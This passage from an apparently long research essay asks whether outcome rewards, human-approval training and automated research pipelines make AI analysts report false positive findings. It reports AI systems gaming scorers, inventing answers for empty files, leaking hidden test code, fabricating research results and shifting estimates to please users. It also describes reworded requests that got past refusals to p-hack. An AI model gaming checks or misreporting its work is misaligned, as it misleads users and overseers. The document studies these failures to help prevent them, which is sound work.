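| 0% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 81.5% | 93.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 67.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 93.5% | 42.3% | 90% |

With no null datasets, an analyst can earn full marks without opening the file by always reporting an effect. With 10% null datasets, the share of unanswerable problems that worked for Shi and colleagues in mathematics, the twenty-test search still earns more than the honest test. The honest test earns more only when more than about a quarter of the datasets are null. Statistics may therefore need a much larger share of null datasets than mathematics needs of unanswerable problems, because a model can often see from the wording that a problem lacks a fact, but it has to test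 a dataset to find out that it is null. Developers can make null data at almost no expense by shuffling a column.

Rewarding refusals can backfire. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching for information, and found that a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led a model trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. Refusing earns more reward than answering whenever the chance of a correct answer is below 5%, which may well be the case for a model at the start of its training. Once the model always refuses, it never receives the higher reward for a correct answer, so it does not learn to answer. A small bonus for reporting no effect could likewise produce an analyst that never reports an effect, which would be correct on all null data but miss every real effect.

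Another approach rewards models for stopping. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) combines a reward for accuracy, which counts justified refusals as correct, with an incentive to stop reasoning once the model detects that information is missing. A similar incentive might discourage an AI analyst from trying many more specifications after the first shows no effect. However, an analyst could stop soonest by running no tests, so the accuracy reward would have to be strong enough to prevent that.

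### How a habit spreads from one task to another

Outcome training can explain false positives on the wage survey only if habits from other tasks carry over. They can carry over because a model uses the same parameters for every question, so adjusting them for one problem also changes its behaviour on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes two opposing accounts of how outcome training affects reward hacking. In the first, the trained model inherits its hacks from the original model. An idealised version of the training makes every rewarded answer more probable by the same factor, so the share of hacks among the rewarded answers stays the same. In the second, reinforcement learning amplifies the hacks.

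Li and colleagues show that the outcome depends partly on how many tasks accept the same wrong answer. Let *V* be the model's average score and *u* the share of training tasks on which the checker accepts a particular answer. Where the checker accepts it, training pushes it up by 1 − *V*. Where the checker rejects it, training pushes it down by *V*. If the model gives the answer equally often everywhere, and an adjustment on one task affects all the others equally, the net push is

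*u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V* = *u* − *V*.

Training therefore makes an answer that most tasks accept more likely until the model's average score reaches that answer's *u*. If every training dataset contains an effect, the answer "there is an effect" has *u* = 1, and training makes it more likely for as long as the model makes any mistakes. If 10% of the datasets are null, *u* is 0.9, and training makes the answer more likely until the model scores 90%. The answer "there is no effect" then has *u* = 0.1, so training makes it less likely as soon as the model scores above 10%. These changes apply to the model's general habit of giving one answer or the other. Training also rewards the model for telling the datasets apart, which can outweigh the habit if the model has the skill.

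To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained a network of about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When the acceptable wrong answer was the same for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% over ten runs, but individual runs ended between 2% and 56%, and the median was below the starting point. With a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) three times larger, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

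The experiment is very far from a commercial model and is mainly useful for showing why studies of larger models could disagree. A reward for p < 0.05 resembles the shared wrong answer more than the separate ones, because a claim of significance can earn it on every dataset. Amplification is most likely under this condition, though whether it happens would still depend on training settings that outsiders usually cannot see.

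### Specification gaming before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) made the broadest comparison of models before and after training that rewards outcomes, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its users would not want. In one, a salesperson can meet a quota only if the model logs an invalid sale. In another, the model must write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong result.

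Researchers compared four pairs of open models, where the second model in each pair was made by training the first with reinforcement learning, mostly on math and coding problems with automatic checks. In all four pairs, the trained model gamed the task more often. The smallest relative increase was 32%, for a pair of OLMo models whose starting model had already been trained to imitate reasoning models. The increase from DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek R1 was 56%, and the largest was 170%.

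Exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. A 43% relative increase would raise a 10% rate to about 14%. If the habit spreads mostly to tasks that resemble the training tasks, the increase for data analysis would fall between these two figures, because an AI analyst writes code but would be rewarded for a claim about the world. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect exploit rates outside coding to rise further as developers train models on a wider range of agent tasks.

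In the setting closest to null data, the model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file for one task is empty. The model can read the scoring program, which checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. An honest model would report that the file is empty. The researchers counted it as gaming if the model invented an answer without mentioning the problem. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist.

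When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which still invented them 7% of the time. Similar permission had much less effect in Liu's experiment. The instructions allowed agents to conclude that nothing was predictable, but the four agents still claimed success on 16% to 44% of null datasets. This is probably because a model can easily tell that a file is empty, while null data contains numbers, some of which will look like an answer after enough attempts.

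The four pairs don't show what in the training caused the increase. Some of the starting models struggled with the more complicated settings, so they could not have cheated even if they were inclined to. Reinforcement learning may have made the trained models more capable without changing their inclinations. The trained models also wrote more often that, for example, a made-up answer would pass, but the starting models may have had the same information without writing it down. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't distinguish between habits learned from rewarded exploits and a general style of reasoning, because they had no access to the training of the commercial models they studied.

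The other results are mixed. Every model gamed its tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped for three of the six models, and each model gamed less with more effort in at least one setting. This weakly supports the idea that an analyst with more time to think would search harder for a significant result.

### Training with a known loophole

When researchers plant a loophole in training, they know which behaviour the reward favoured. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes two environments that induce reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that score its code. In the other, a medical conversation, sycophantic answers earn part of the reward. The paper compares remedies, including a penalty for attempts that a detector identifies as hacks.

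*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, found that exploits learned on one task carried over to other tasks in ["structured but limited ways"]. It also found that, in several cases, exploits lasted longer when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had learned them by copying another model. Ordinary performance measures sometimes stayed level or improved meanwhile, so a developer tracking only those measures would not have noticed the exploits.

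Hacks can also be hard to produce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, which the group built to study how hacking emerges. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the group expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise a readiness to hack from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily when EleutherAI trained them on examples. The same reward can therefore create a general habit in one model and an isolated trick in another, so a result from one family of models is weak evidence about another.

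Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the problem worsens as the language model drifts away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, which is why developers add a penalty for drifting. Denison and colleagues (2024) examined whether rewarding one hack leads to tampering with the reward itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite that paper and MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied hacks learned in a developer's production training, as evidence that reinforcing some hacks can generalise to worse behaviour. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the harms in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study and a related one include sabotage of code and of human oversight,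 and deception about the use of tools.

Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 environments they knew to be vulnerable to reward hacking. According to Naboulsi's summary, the model then misbehaved far outside those environments, and in 27% of episodes its reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader. Yet the model scored no worse than before training on many standard alignment tests. If significance-seeking arose in the same way, a general audit could miss it too, and only a test on null data would be likely to find it.

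Inoculation prompting tries to limit the spread of a hack rather than prevent the hack itself. The developer adds a line to the training prompts that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and shows less of it when not asked. A developer who could not remove a reward for small p-values might tell the model during training to find the smallest p-value it can, hoping that it would search when asked and run a planned test otherwise. The model would still be open to such requests from users, as Claude Code was when researchers told it to select the results that fitted their hypothesis.

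Together, these studies are weaker evidence than they may appear. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of evidence for several dangerous tendencies in models released up to mid-2025, and judged reward hacking "weakly plausible". Two of the studies they reviewed found that models can move from simple gaming to tampering with their reward, but the base rates were low, and neither showed that this happens under natural conditions. Uuk and colleagues add that striking positive findings attract more attention than null ones, so their sample probably overrepresents positive findings.

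### Shortcuts on science problems

Observations of finished models provide less evidence about causes, because nobody outside the developer knows which rewards shaped them, but they do show what answer-only scoring fails to catch. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models judged whether each solution took a shortcut, meaning that it replaced the reasoning the problem was meant to test with guessing, search or recall. The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Depending on the model, 8% to 44% of correct answers on the hard problems came from shortcuts. These figures are probably too low, because the panel missed 39% of the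 shortcuts that human experts had identified in a sample of 300 solutions.

In one example, a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root (about 200,162), tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied sequences of the primes it found until a product matched. The paper counts this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. The answer is still certain to be correct because a number has only one prime factorisation, but a statistical result found by search has no such guarantee of being correct.

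The paper also gives only suggestive evidence that shortcuts are more common where the model can easily check a candidate answer. The rate was 16% on a set of physics problems, whose answers are often formulas, and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A significance threshold is extremely easy to check, because the software prints the p-value after every regression and the agent knows at once whether it has succeeded.

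Under the strictest instructions, which prohibited shortcuts and let the model say that it could not solve the problem rigorously, shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions and refusals rose from none to 22.5%. Total accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Liu's 5% sentence had a similar effect on Opus, which gave up most of its false claims and kept more than half of its true ones. Both results suggest that models can apply a stricter standard than their default, which fits a learned habit better than a lack of skill.

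Newer models often take fewer shortcuts than older ones, which complicates the case against outcome training, because the rate should rise if that training steadily built up the habit. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Greater ability explains part of the declines, because a model that can solve a problem has less need of a shortcut, but the rate also fell on problems the models could not solve cleanly. Developers may be training against shortcuts while other parts of the training encourage them, and the net effect can differ between releases.

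Open-ended tasks seem to leave more room for gaming than narrow ones. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that under ordinary instructions, 17 models gamed the scorer in 30.5% of open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of narrow ones.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, ran into the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than the GPT-6.1 Sol in Liu's experiment. METR (2026) was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained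 hidden code that revealed the contents of the secret tests.

| How METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| Discarded | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They differ by a factor of more than twenty, even though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. A p-value has the same weakness, since the meaning of 0.03 depends on whether the agent ran a single planned test or discarded nineteen others. METR could at least inspect the attempts, but the economist can't if she receives only the report.

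METR's evaluation isn't evidence that outcome training caused the cheating. METR notes that the prompts in its testing software and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The behaviour also extends to research. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in documentation quoted by the trade publication R&D World. It is uncertain whether cheating on software tasks predicts false claims on null data. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later version of the model METR evaluated, had the lowest false-positive rate of Liu's four agents, but the two versions may differ too much for this to be strong evidence against a connection.

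### The experiment that is missing

The direct test would be to train copies of one model under different rewards and then give them all the same null data. Separating the possible causes would take at least four copies.

| Copy | Datasets used in training | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | No further training |
| Significance-rewarded | Half null, half with an effect | A report of p < 0.05 |
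| Correct verdicts, effects only | All with an effect | A correct verdict |
| Correct verdicts, mixed | Half null, half with an effect | A correct verdict |

After training, each copy would analyse new datasets from unrelated subjects, under a neutral request that allowed it to report no effect. Some datasets would need to contain real effects, because otherwise a copy that never claims an effect would look best. The researchers would also keep a full record of the code each copy ran, to see whether a rise in false claims came from running more tests, reporting selectively or misreading the output.

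If the significance-rewarded copy claimed more effects on null data than the copy trained on correct verdicts from mixed data, that would show that rewarding significance can teach a habit that outlasts the reward. A similar rise in the effects-only copy would matter more in practice, because developers could cause it without rewarding significance. They would only have to train on questions that always have a positive answer, much as Shi and colleagues trained on problems that always had a solution. If neither copy claimed more effects, imitation of published papers and compliance with the request would become more likely explanations for significance-seeking.

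Comparing a trained copy only with the starting model would not be enough, because training might make the model better at running analyses, and a model that runs more analyses has more chances to find something. The comparison between copies with equal amounts of training avoids this problem.

The experiment would have to be larger than most so far. If each copy analyzed different datasets, it would need about 290 null datasets per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 20% to 30%. With Liu's 110, the chance would be about 40%. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times. In the multiplication experiment, the share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs with identical settings, so a single trained copy could support either conclusion.

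Even a clear result would show only what a reward for significance can do, not what happened in a commercial model whose training tasks are private. Researchers could immediately run a cheaper study on released models. DeepSeek V3 and R1, like Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, offer a comparison of models before and after reasoning training, and each pair could be given the same shuffled wage survey. The difference between the two models would not isolate the effect of the reward, for the same reasons that limit the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. But if R1 claimed no more effects than V3 on null data, it would be much less plausible that reasoning training alone creates significance-seeking.

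## Whether training on human approval adds to the pressure for positive results

Developers also train language models on people's opinions of their answers, and people tend to prefer good news. An economist who hopes that her training course works may rate a report of higher wages above a report of no effect, even if both come from the same shuffled file. A model trained on enough ratings like hers could become sycophantic and give users the results they hope for. Unlike a reward for significance, this would push the model towards an effect when the user hopes for one and away from it when she doesn't.

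### How ratings can reward a welcome result

A reward model turns people's comparisons into scores. In the usual version, the gap between the scores *r* of two answers determines how often a rater should prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose raters compare two reports on the shuffled wage survey, one claiming the gain among women under forty and the other claiming no effect. In 20% of comparisons, the rater notices that the gain came from a search and picks the honest report. In the other 80%, the reports look equally competent, and the rater picks the one with the positive result 70% of the time. The false report wins 56% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7), so the reward model scores it 0.24 higher (ln(0.56/0.44)).

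Training can turn this small gap into a strong tendency to write the false report. The policy that best balances score against the penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the odds of the false report by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty's weight. A model that initially wrote the false report 20% of the time would write it 24% of the time with β = 1, and 74% of the time with β = 0.1. Real training stops short of the best policy, so these figures only illustrate how a slight preference can grow.

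The raters' ability to spot the fault matters more than their hope for a positive result. If they caught the search for significance in more than half of the comparisons, they would choose the honest report more often, even if they chose the positive one in all the rest. But a rater who reads only the finished report has little chance of catching the search, because the report omits the nineteen other regressions.

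If requests say what the user hopes for, the reward model could learn from such ratings to reward agreement with that hope. If they don't, and raters find "the course worked" more satisfying than "no detectable difference", it could learn to reward positive findings in general. That would give an agent a fixed preference for positive results, much like a direct reward for significance.

### Sycophancy in older and newer models

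Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the first step, that raters reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they examined assistants trained on human feedback and the human judgments used in that training. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Approval training is probably not the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues suspected that models also learn it by imitating text in which people often agree with each other.

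*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics problems and medical questions, and found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, ranging from 57% for ChatGPT to 62% for Gemini. The total overstates the harm because it includes cases in which giving way to the user led the model to the correct answer. All three models are now old.

Anthropic more recently found a much lower rate of sycophancy, 9%, in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. The fall from 58% to 9% doesn't measure progress, because Anthropic was measuring its own product and counted ordinary conversations instead of trying to provoke the behaviour. The variation between subjects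 is more informative. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships, subjects where users have strong feelings and nobody can look up the right answer. Choosing among defensible regressions is more like those subjects than arithmetic is, although none of these tests involved data.

### What a wish to please predicts about data analysis

Researchers usually hope for an effect, so an agent that sought their approval would usually look like one that sought significance. The two would behave differently when the user hopes to find nothing. A drug company would like to hear that its drug does not raise the risk of heart attacks. The economist would like to hear that trainees and other workers earned the same before the course began, since an earlier gap would undermine her comparison. In these cases, an agent seeking significance would tend to find a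 difference, while an agent seeking approval would tend to miss one.

Sycophancy is hard to measure because a user's opinion can also be evidence. In *Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies measured only how far a model's behaviour shifted or how much accuracy it lost. They compare the model's shift with the shift a rational agent would make on learning the user's view.

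The economist's confidence can be evidence about whether a significant result is true. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, one in ten had a real effect, and a significant result from one planned test was true 64% of the time. If the economist knows her field well and her confidence justifies raising that one in ten to one in two, the 64% becomes 94%. An agent would then be right to claim an effect more readily after hearing from her.

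A user's confidence should not change the regression coefficient, and her wish for a particular answer is much weaker evidence than her knowledge. If the AI's estimate from the same data changes with what the user wants, that is therefore a better sign of sycophancy than a verdict that changes with what she believes.

### One set of hospital prices, three requests

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, ran this test on simulated data with a known true effect. The data covered five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. The mergers raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. Each rise grew gradually to its full size, which it reached between 11 and 24 months after the merger. The full rise averaged 4.17% over all six departments and about 8.3% over the three affected ones.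 A competent regression that pools every department and every month after the merger gives only 1.8%, because it averages in departments and months with no effect.

Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI received the same file with one of three requests. The neutral request asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The second began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and the third asked the model to show that they did not. Each model answered each request 30 times, or 15 times for Google's models, which cost far more to run. Allen and Peterson repeated everything on a copy of the data relabelled as shops and sales, producing 2,160 responses in total. GPT-5.2 extracted the estimates from the responses without being shown which model or request had produced them. A research assistant checked 46 of the responses, and more than 97% of the effect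 sizes agreed to within one percentage point.

The design separates two ways of being wrong. Errors under the neutral request show inability, which Allen and Peterson treat as a lack of intelligence. Changes between requests show yielding, which they treat as a lack of integrity. They measure yielding by the share of its estimate that a model gives up when the user wants to see no rise:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate.

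A model that estimated 2% under the neutral request and 0.5% under pressure would have a compliance of 75%.

The strongest models tended to report larger effects when asked to show a rise and smaller ones when asked to show none. The reductions were especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Newer models and those that were more accurate under the neutral request tended to shift their results further toward what the user wanted. Scores on a nine-point scale that combined sound method with correct results also fell under pressure, most when the user wanted no rise. The relabelled data showed the same pattern.

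The reductions are hard to explain as a drive for significance. The data contained a real effect that these models could find, and they shrank it because the user wanted it gone. Compliance with the request, one of the explanations listed earlier for the economist's false report, predicts this result.

The apparent trade-off between accuracy and stability is less certain, because the measure favours weak models. A model that finds no effect under the neutral request has no finding to abandon, so it scores zero for compliance and appears resistant to pressure. This could explain some of the trade-off. Every dataset also contained a real effect, so the study can't show how often asking for an increase would lead a model to report one from null data.

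Another objection is that the requests are worded as instructions. A model might reasonably read "Use the attached dataset to show this effect" as a request for the best available case, as a lawyer would. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present its findings charitably without changing the conclusions. Their reply works if a model changes its answer to a fixed question. It works less well if the model changes the question, since 1.8% overall and 8.3% in the affected departments are both correct, but a report that gave only one of them would still mislead.

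Allen and Peterson suggest that approval training may teach models to respond to what raters implicitly want, and that more capable models are better at inferring those wishes and know more ways to satisfy them. They did not vary the training, so this remains a conjecture. *Inference after coding agents* found that the latest models resist an assigned belief, which seems to conflict with this suggestion. Both may be true, because an assigned belief is not necessarily what the user wants, and approval training would mainly teach a model to respond to what the user wants.

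### When the welcome answer is correct

Aiming for the result a user expects can make an agent more accurate. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a companion to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested whether Claude Code and Codex could reproduce published results. Some tasks could not be completed with the materials supplied, and the correct response was to report this. The researchers then added a confirmatory prompt, the kind that asks an agent to try other defensible approaches and select the one closest to the original finding.

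*Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's blog post about using Codex, reports that with the confirmatory prompt, Codex's accuracy on reproducible tasks rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, while its detection of tasks that could not be reproduced fell from 90% to 60%. Both agents abandoned correct judgements that an analysis could not be completed and made up plausible results, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper.

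The prompt helped when the published figure was reproducible and hurt when it wasn't, as one would expect of a proxy. A developer who tested only reproducible tasks would see an improvement. The researchers point out that a user can cause the same search in good faith by describing the task in terms of the expected result.

A user's wish for a particular result can also change which analyses an agent runs without changing its conclusion. In the immigration experiment in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Codex's conclusions barely changed when the prompt told it to select results that fitted the hypothesis. But the share of its estimates that were positive and significant, and so contradicted the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%.

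### Meta's agent for A/B tests

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes the agent at Meta that sometimes recommended dropping unfavourable days of data. The staff who use it want their product changes to succeed. Meta had designed the agent to prevent errors. The model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, while fixed code computes every number it reports. Of the agent's 97 packaged procedures, 17 concern statistical validity, more than any other category.

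These controls prevent invented numbers, but the agent can still choose which numbers to report. If a product change has no effect, a four-week test has about a 19% chance of showing a significant result in at least one of the four weeks. The chance is higher if the experimenter asks for any significant seven-day period, because there are 22 overlapping ones to choose from. The agent could then report a correctly computed p-value for whichever period was significant.

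Meta's audits check finished sessions for this kind of selection. They flag searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended after someone has seen the results. They allow wide searches for faults, but require product launch decisions to rest on the metrics and duration fixed beforehand. The paper doesn't report how many sessions were affected, or how the agent behaved with experimenters who were indifferent to the result, so it can't distinguish sycophancy from plain obedience.

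### Refusals, and requests that get past them

Agents don't give users everything they ask for. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) gave the two coding agents data from four published papers with null or nearly null results. They combined two framings of the task with four levels of nudge, including a neutral request, a stated expectation about the direction of the effect, and direct pressure for significance. They ran each combination of paper, framing, nudge and agent ten times, for a total of 640 runs.

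Published null results suit the question because they provide an answer to compare with the agent's. However, a study can miss a real effect, so a null result does not guarantee that there is no effect, and the agent may have seen the papers in training. Ten runs per combination is also a small sample. An agent that p-hacked 10% of the time would be honest in all ten runs about 35% of the time.

The agents refused explicit requests to p-hack but complied with one reworded version. The refusals are evidence against a general drive for significance, because if training had made a small p-value a goal in itself, an explicit request for one would have given the agents both a reason and permission to pursue it. When an agent refused, some other standard outweighed any pull toward significance.

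That standard need not be statistical validity, though. Developers and raters disapprove of open misconduct, so approval training would teach a model to refuse a request that looks like cheating and to help with one that looks like careful research. Asher and colleagues found both behaviors, which fits this account. But a model that cared about validity and was fooled by the rewording would behave the same way.

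*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) helps to distinguish failing to recognise misconduct from recognising it and helping anyway. The researchers rewrote requests for help with misconduct, changing one feature at a time, and gave eight models the original and edited versions. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% when a request to do something was reworded as a question about whether it was acceptable. The models still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct. Failure to recognise misconduct therefore can't account for most of the help they gave, and they often assisted with actions they would have condemned if asked for an opinion.

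Some of this gap may be less troubling than it looks, because calling a practice unacceptable answers the user's question, while declining to carry it out disappoints the user. But training on human approval would be expected to make models reluctant to disappoint users.

The same study found two smaller associations relevant to significance-seeking. Models refused less often when the requested output could be factually correct but misleading by omission, like the paragraph about women under forty, and when the user presented the request as a way to improve a document. Each difference was 7 percentage points.

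Resistance also differs between developers. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models with requests that ranged from honest curiosity to blatant academic fraud. All 13 models could be used for fraud or junk science. When the requests were repeated, the versions of Claude resisted most, while versions of Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. The differences suggest that developers' choices matter, but we can't tell which choices, because their models differ in much more than approval training.

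Researchers could test the effect of approval more directly by training two copies of a model on ratings of the same analyses. The first copy's raters would read only the final reports, while the second copy's raters would also read the full record of the code. If approval training causes significance-seeking, the first copy should make more false claims on null data when the user hopes for an effect, and miss more real effects when the user hopes for none.

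Some agents have also moved away from attractive results unprompted. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two AI research projects. Seven of eleven people asked had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The researchers read the model's raw output and all the code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments behind the conclusions. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, invented or misrepresented results five times. The agent in charge had been instructed to check their work and caught every case.

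Two projects can't establish how often this happens, and they don't rule out approval-seeking. Some of the researchers' collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was close to reward hacking. An agent that has learned that careful readers approve of modest claims could give up a real finding too soon, much as the models in Allen and Peterson's experiment gave up a real price rise.

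## Publication-style rewards in automated research systems

A research system can favour positive findings even if none of its agents has learned to seek them or to please anyone. It only has to produce many results and keep the ones that look best. A score or selection step that favours output resembling a publishable paper creates a publication-style incentive, and human science had such incentives long before automation.

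### Laboratories that never cheat

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated a scientific community in which every researcher is honest. Its 100 laboratories differ in effort, meaning the care they take to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each round of the simulation has four steps:

1. A laboratory with effort *e* starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, because careful work takes longer.
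2. It tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. The laboratory detects a true effect with probability *W*, its power, and reports a false one with probability *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).
3. It publishes a positive result and earns a point. Journals never take a negative result on a new hypothesis.
4. An old laboratory closes. Out of ten laboratories drawn at random, the one with the most points founds a replacement, which copies its methods with occasional small random changes.

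In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, all laboratories start with 80% power and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. When they held power fixed and let effort vary from one generation to the next, effort fell steadily over a million rounds and the share of false findings rose. Effort fell without any laboratory deciding to be careless, because those that happened to take slightly less care published more, so more newcomers copied them.

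The formulas show how strong this pressure is. The table gives the expected output of four laboratories over 100 rounds, all with 80% power.

| Effort | Studies | Positive results published | Share of published results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 30 | 70 | 12.9 | 56% |
| 10 | 80 | 25.6 | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 68 | 88% |

The most careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the most careful one. It runs only 1.6 times as many studies, so most of its advantage comes from false positives, which make each study over five times as likely to be publishable. The careless laboratory also finds more true effects, eight per 100 rounds compared with five, but it publishes them alongside 60 false ones.

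Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication reduced the original laboratory's payoff by 100 times what the finding had added. Their *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023) reports a coding error in a related set of runs, where laboratories were supposed to evolve their own replication rates but the program kept using the starting rate. The error should not affect the runs with a fixed rate, and Smaldino and McElreath maintain that their conclusions hold. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an attempt to rebuild the model that began without their involvement.

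Publishing negative results would help more. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* asks how common or prestigious negative results would have to be to offset the selection, and notes that journals publish many more of them when they accept studies before the results are known. In the model, if a negative result earned as much as a positive one, every finished study would earn one point. The careless laboratory's advantage would shrink from nearly nine times to 1.6 times, and the remaining advantage would come entirely from speed.

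The model shows that honest people can produce this outcome, but not that they have done so. Smaldino and McElreath's real-world evidence is 44 reviews of statistical power in the behavioural and social sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24% and did not improve over the period. Selection would explain this, but so would a lack of money for larger samples.

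### The loop inside The AI Scientist-v2

Smaldino and McElreath's process needs methods that vary, consequences that depend on the method, and newcomers that inherit what succeeded. An automated research system can provide all three within a single project. One example is The AI Scientist-v2, an open-source system that can take a research task and produce a finished paper without human help. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, describe how it works:

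1. The user supplies a task, often with data and a way to measure success.
2. The system writes an idea file that proposes experiments.
3. It runs several candidate experiments, each with its own plan, code and results, and arranges them as a branching tree.
4. A selection step compares the whole set of candidates and picks the most promising one, either to develop further or to report.
5. The system writes the paper, with feedback from a model that can read images as well as text.

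The selection step decides which candidates later experiments build on, so what the system reports depends on the selection criteria. Luo and colleagues found that this step had access to each candidate's results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to use only once, to measure the finished method.

Suppose five programs each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the system tests each on 1,000 examples. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 71.7% on average, and the best of a hundred will score about 73.6%. A paper that reported only the winner would claim an improvement that came from luck. This is the same error as reporting only the smallest of twenty p-values, and it occurs even if every experiment is sound.

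Luo and colleagues call the selection step a reward function, but it doesn't train anything, so its score is a reward only in the looser sense of a target within the current task. The selection step is also part of the program around the model, so a model with no preference for good-looking results would still produce papers full of them.

### What the selection step keeps

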